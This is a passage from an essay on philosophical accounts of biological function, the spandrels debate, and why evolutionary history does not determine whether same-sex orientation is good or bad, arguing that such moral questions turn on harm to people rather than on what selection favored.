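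Christie and colleagues argue that selected effects often fail to explain why a trait exists, especially when its success depends on how common it is or on a varying environment. In the side-blotched lizards, we might say the yellow type's function is to sneak matings, but this doesn't explain why the type persists without taking over. It does so because sneaking works best when orange males are common. Similarly, even if gay people had evolved to help relatives, this function alone would not explain why only a few percent of people are gay.

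In the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined a trait's function without reference to its history, as its typical contribution to individual survival and reproduction among members of the same species, sex and age group. On his account, a trait is dysfunctional if it contributes much less than is typical. Boorse allowed for normal polymorphism, meaning that a healthy species can include several types, such as people with different blood groups or eye colors.

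Exclusive same-sex attraction seems to be a dysfunction on Boorse's account, because it typically lowers reproduction. The fact that it is fairly common does not make it a normal polymorphism, since tooth decay is common too. A better argument for calling it normal would be that it is an alternative type that does about as well as the usual one by other means, as faeder ruffs may. But Boorse measures function by the individual's own survival and reproduction, so extra nieces and nephews would not obviously count. His definition fixes which unit to judge, while on the selected-effects account that depends on the history of selection.

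Social change would also affect the two accounts' classifications differently. If fertility treatment let gay people have as many children as anyone else, the orientation might no longer count as a dysfunction on Boorse's account. Its classification on the selected-effects account would stay the same, at least until selection had time to act in the new conditions.

### Spandrels and invented purposes

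In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every trait has a purpose. Their example was St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. The tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which they called spandrels, are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, although the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided an organism into parts, imagined a use for each, and invented another use whenever the first proved wrong. They compared this reasoning to that of Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed noses were made to hold spectacles.

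Adaptationists, who look first for a trait's benefits, have a good reply. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that all scientists work by trying one hypothesis after another. Nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance, so it makes sense to test possible functions first. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later pointed out that builders could have filled the corners under a dome in other ways, so even the spandrels were partly a choice.

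Research on same-sex orientation partly fits Gould and Lewontin's objection, since researchers have proposed one benefit after another and none has strong support. But most of these proposals made testable predictions, some of which failed. The objection applies more strongly to claims that the trait must be useful because it is common, or to a theory that its supporters revise after every negative result.

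Calling the trait a by-product also requires evidence like that biologists have for sickle-cell disease. Signs of selection in DNA would not be enough. The blog post *Does teleology hang on in Venice* notes that it is relatively easy to detect that selection has acted on part of a genome, but much harder to identify the trait it favored. For example, variants linked to same-sex behavior could show clear signs of selection because they affect risk-taking, and the function of the orientation would still be uncertain.

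### Why function does not settle value

Proof that selection had never favored same-sex orientation would show that there is something wrong with being gay only if people ought to do what selection favored. Someone who took proof of the opposite to mean that being gay is acceptable, because evolution intended it, would need the same premise.

Hardly anyone believes that premise when it is applied consistently. It implies that nuns, couples who use contraception and people who adopt unrelated children instead of having their own are acting wrongly, and that Donald Cline, who fathered dozens of children by deceiving his patients, acted well. Sotala mentions sexual jealousy as something selection favored, but that does not excuse a man who attacks his wife out of jealousy.

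Defending same-sex orientation by saying that selection intended it is also risky, because the evidence can change. Gay men did not become less entitled to respect when the evidence for a benefit to their female relatives weakened. The accusation that selection did not intend it is no better, because selection intends nothing, and the same is true of every human trait, including heterosexuality.

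Even if natural selection had intended something for humans, that would not settle the matter. Soares remarks that if evolution could tell people it had wanted them to stick to their genes, they would not particularly care. A developer's goal for an AI system matters to the developer and to the people the system affects because they have to live with what it does, whereas natural selection has no interests that a childless person could harm.

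Medicine makes a similar distinction. Boorse treated disease as a biological category and left open whether any particular disease is bad for the person who has it. The psychiatric theorist Jerome Wakefield counts a mental dysfunction as a disorder only if it causes harm. When the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that homosexuality did not regularly cause distress or impair social functioning. Evidence about gay people's lives could confirm or refute that claim, regardless of how many children their ancestors had.
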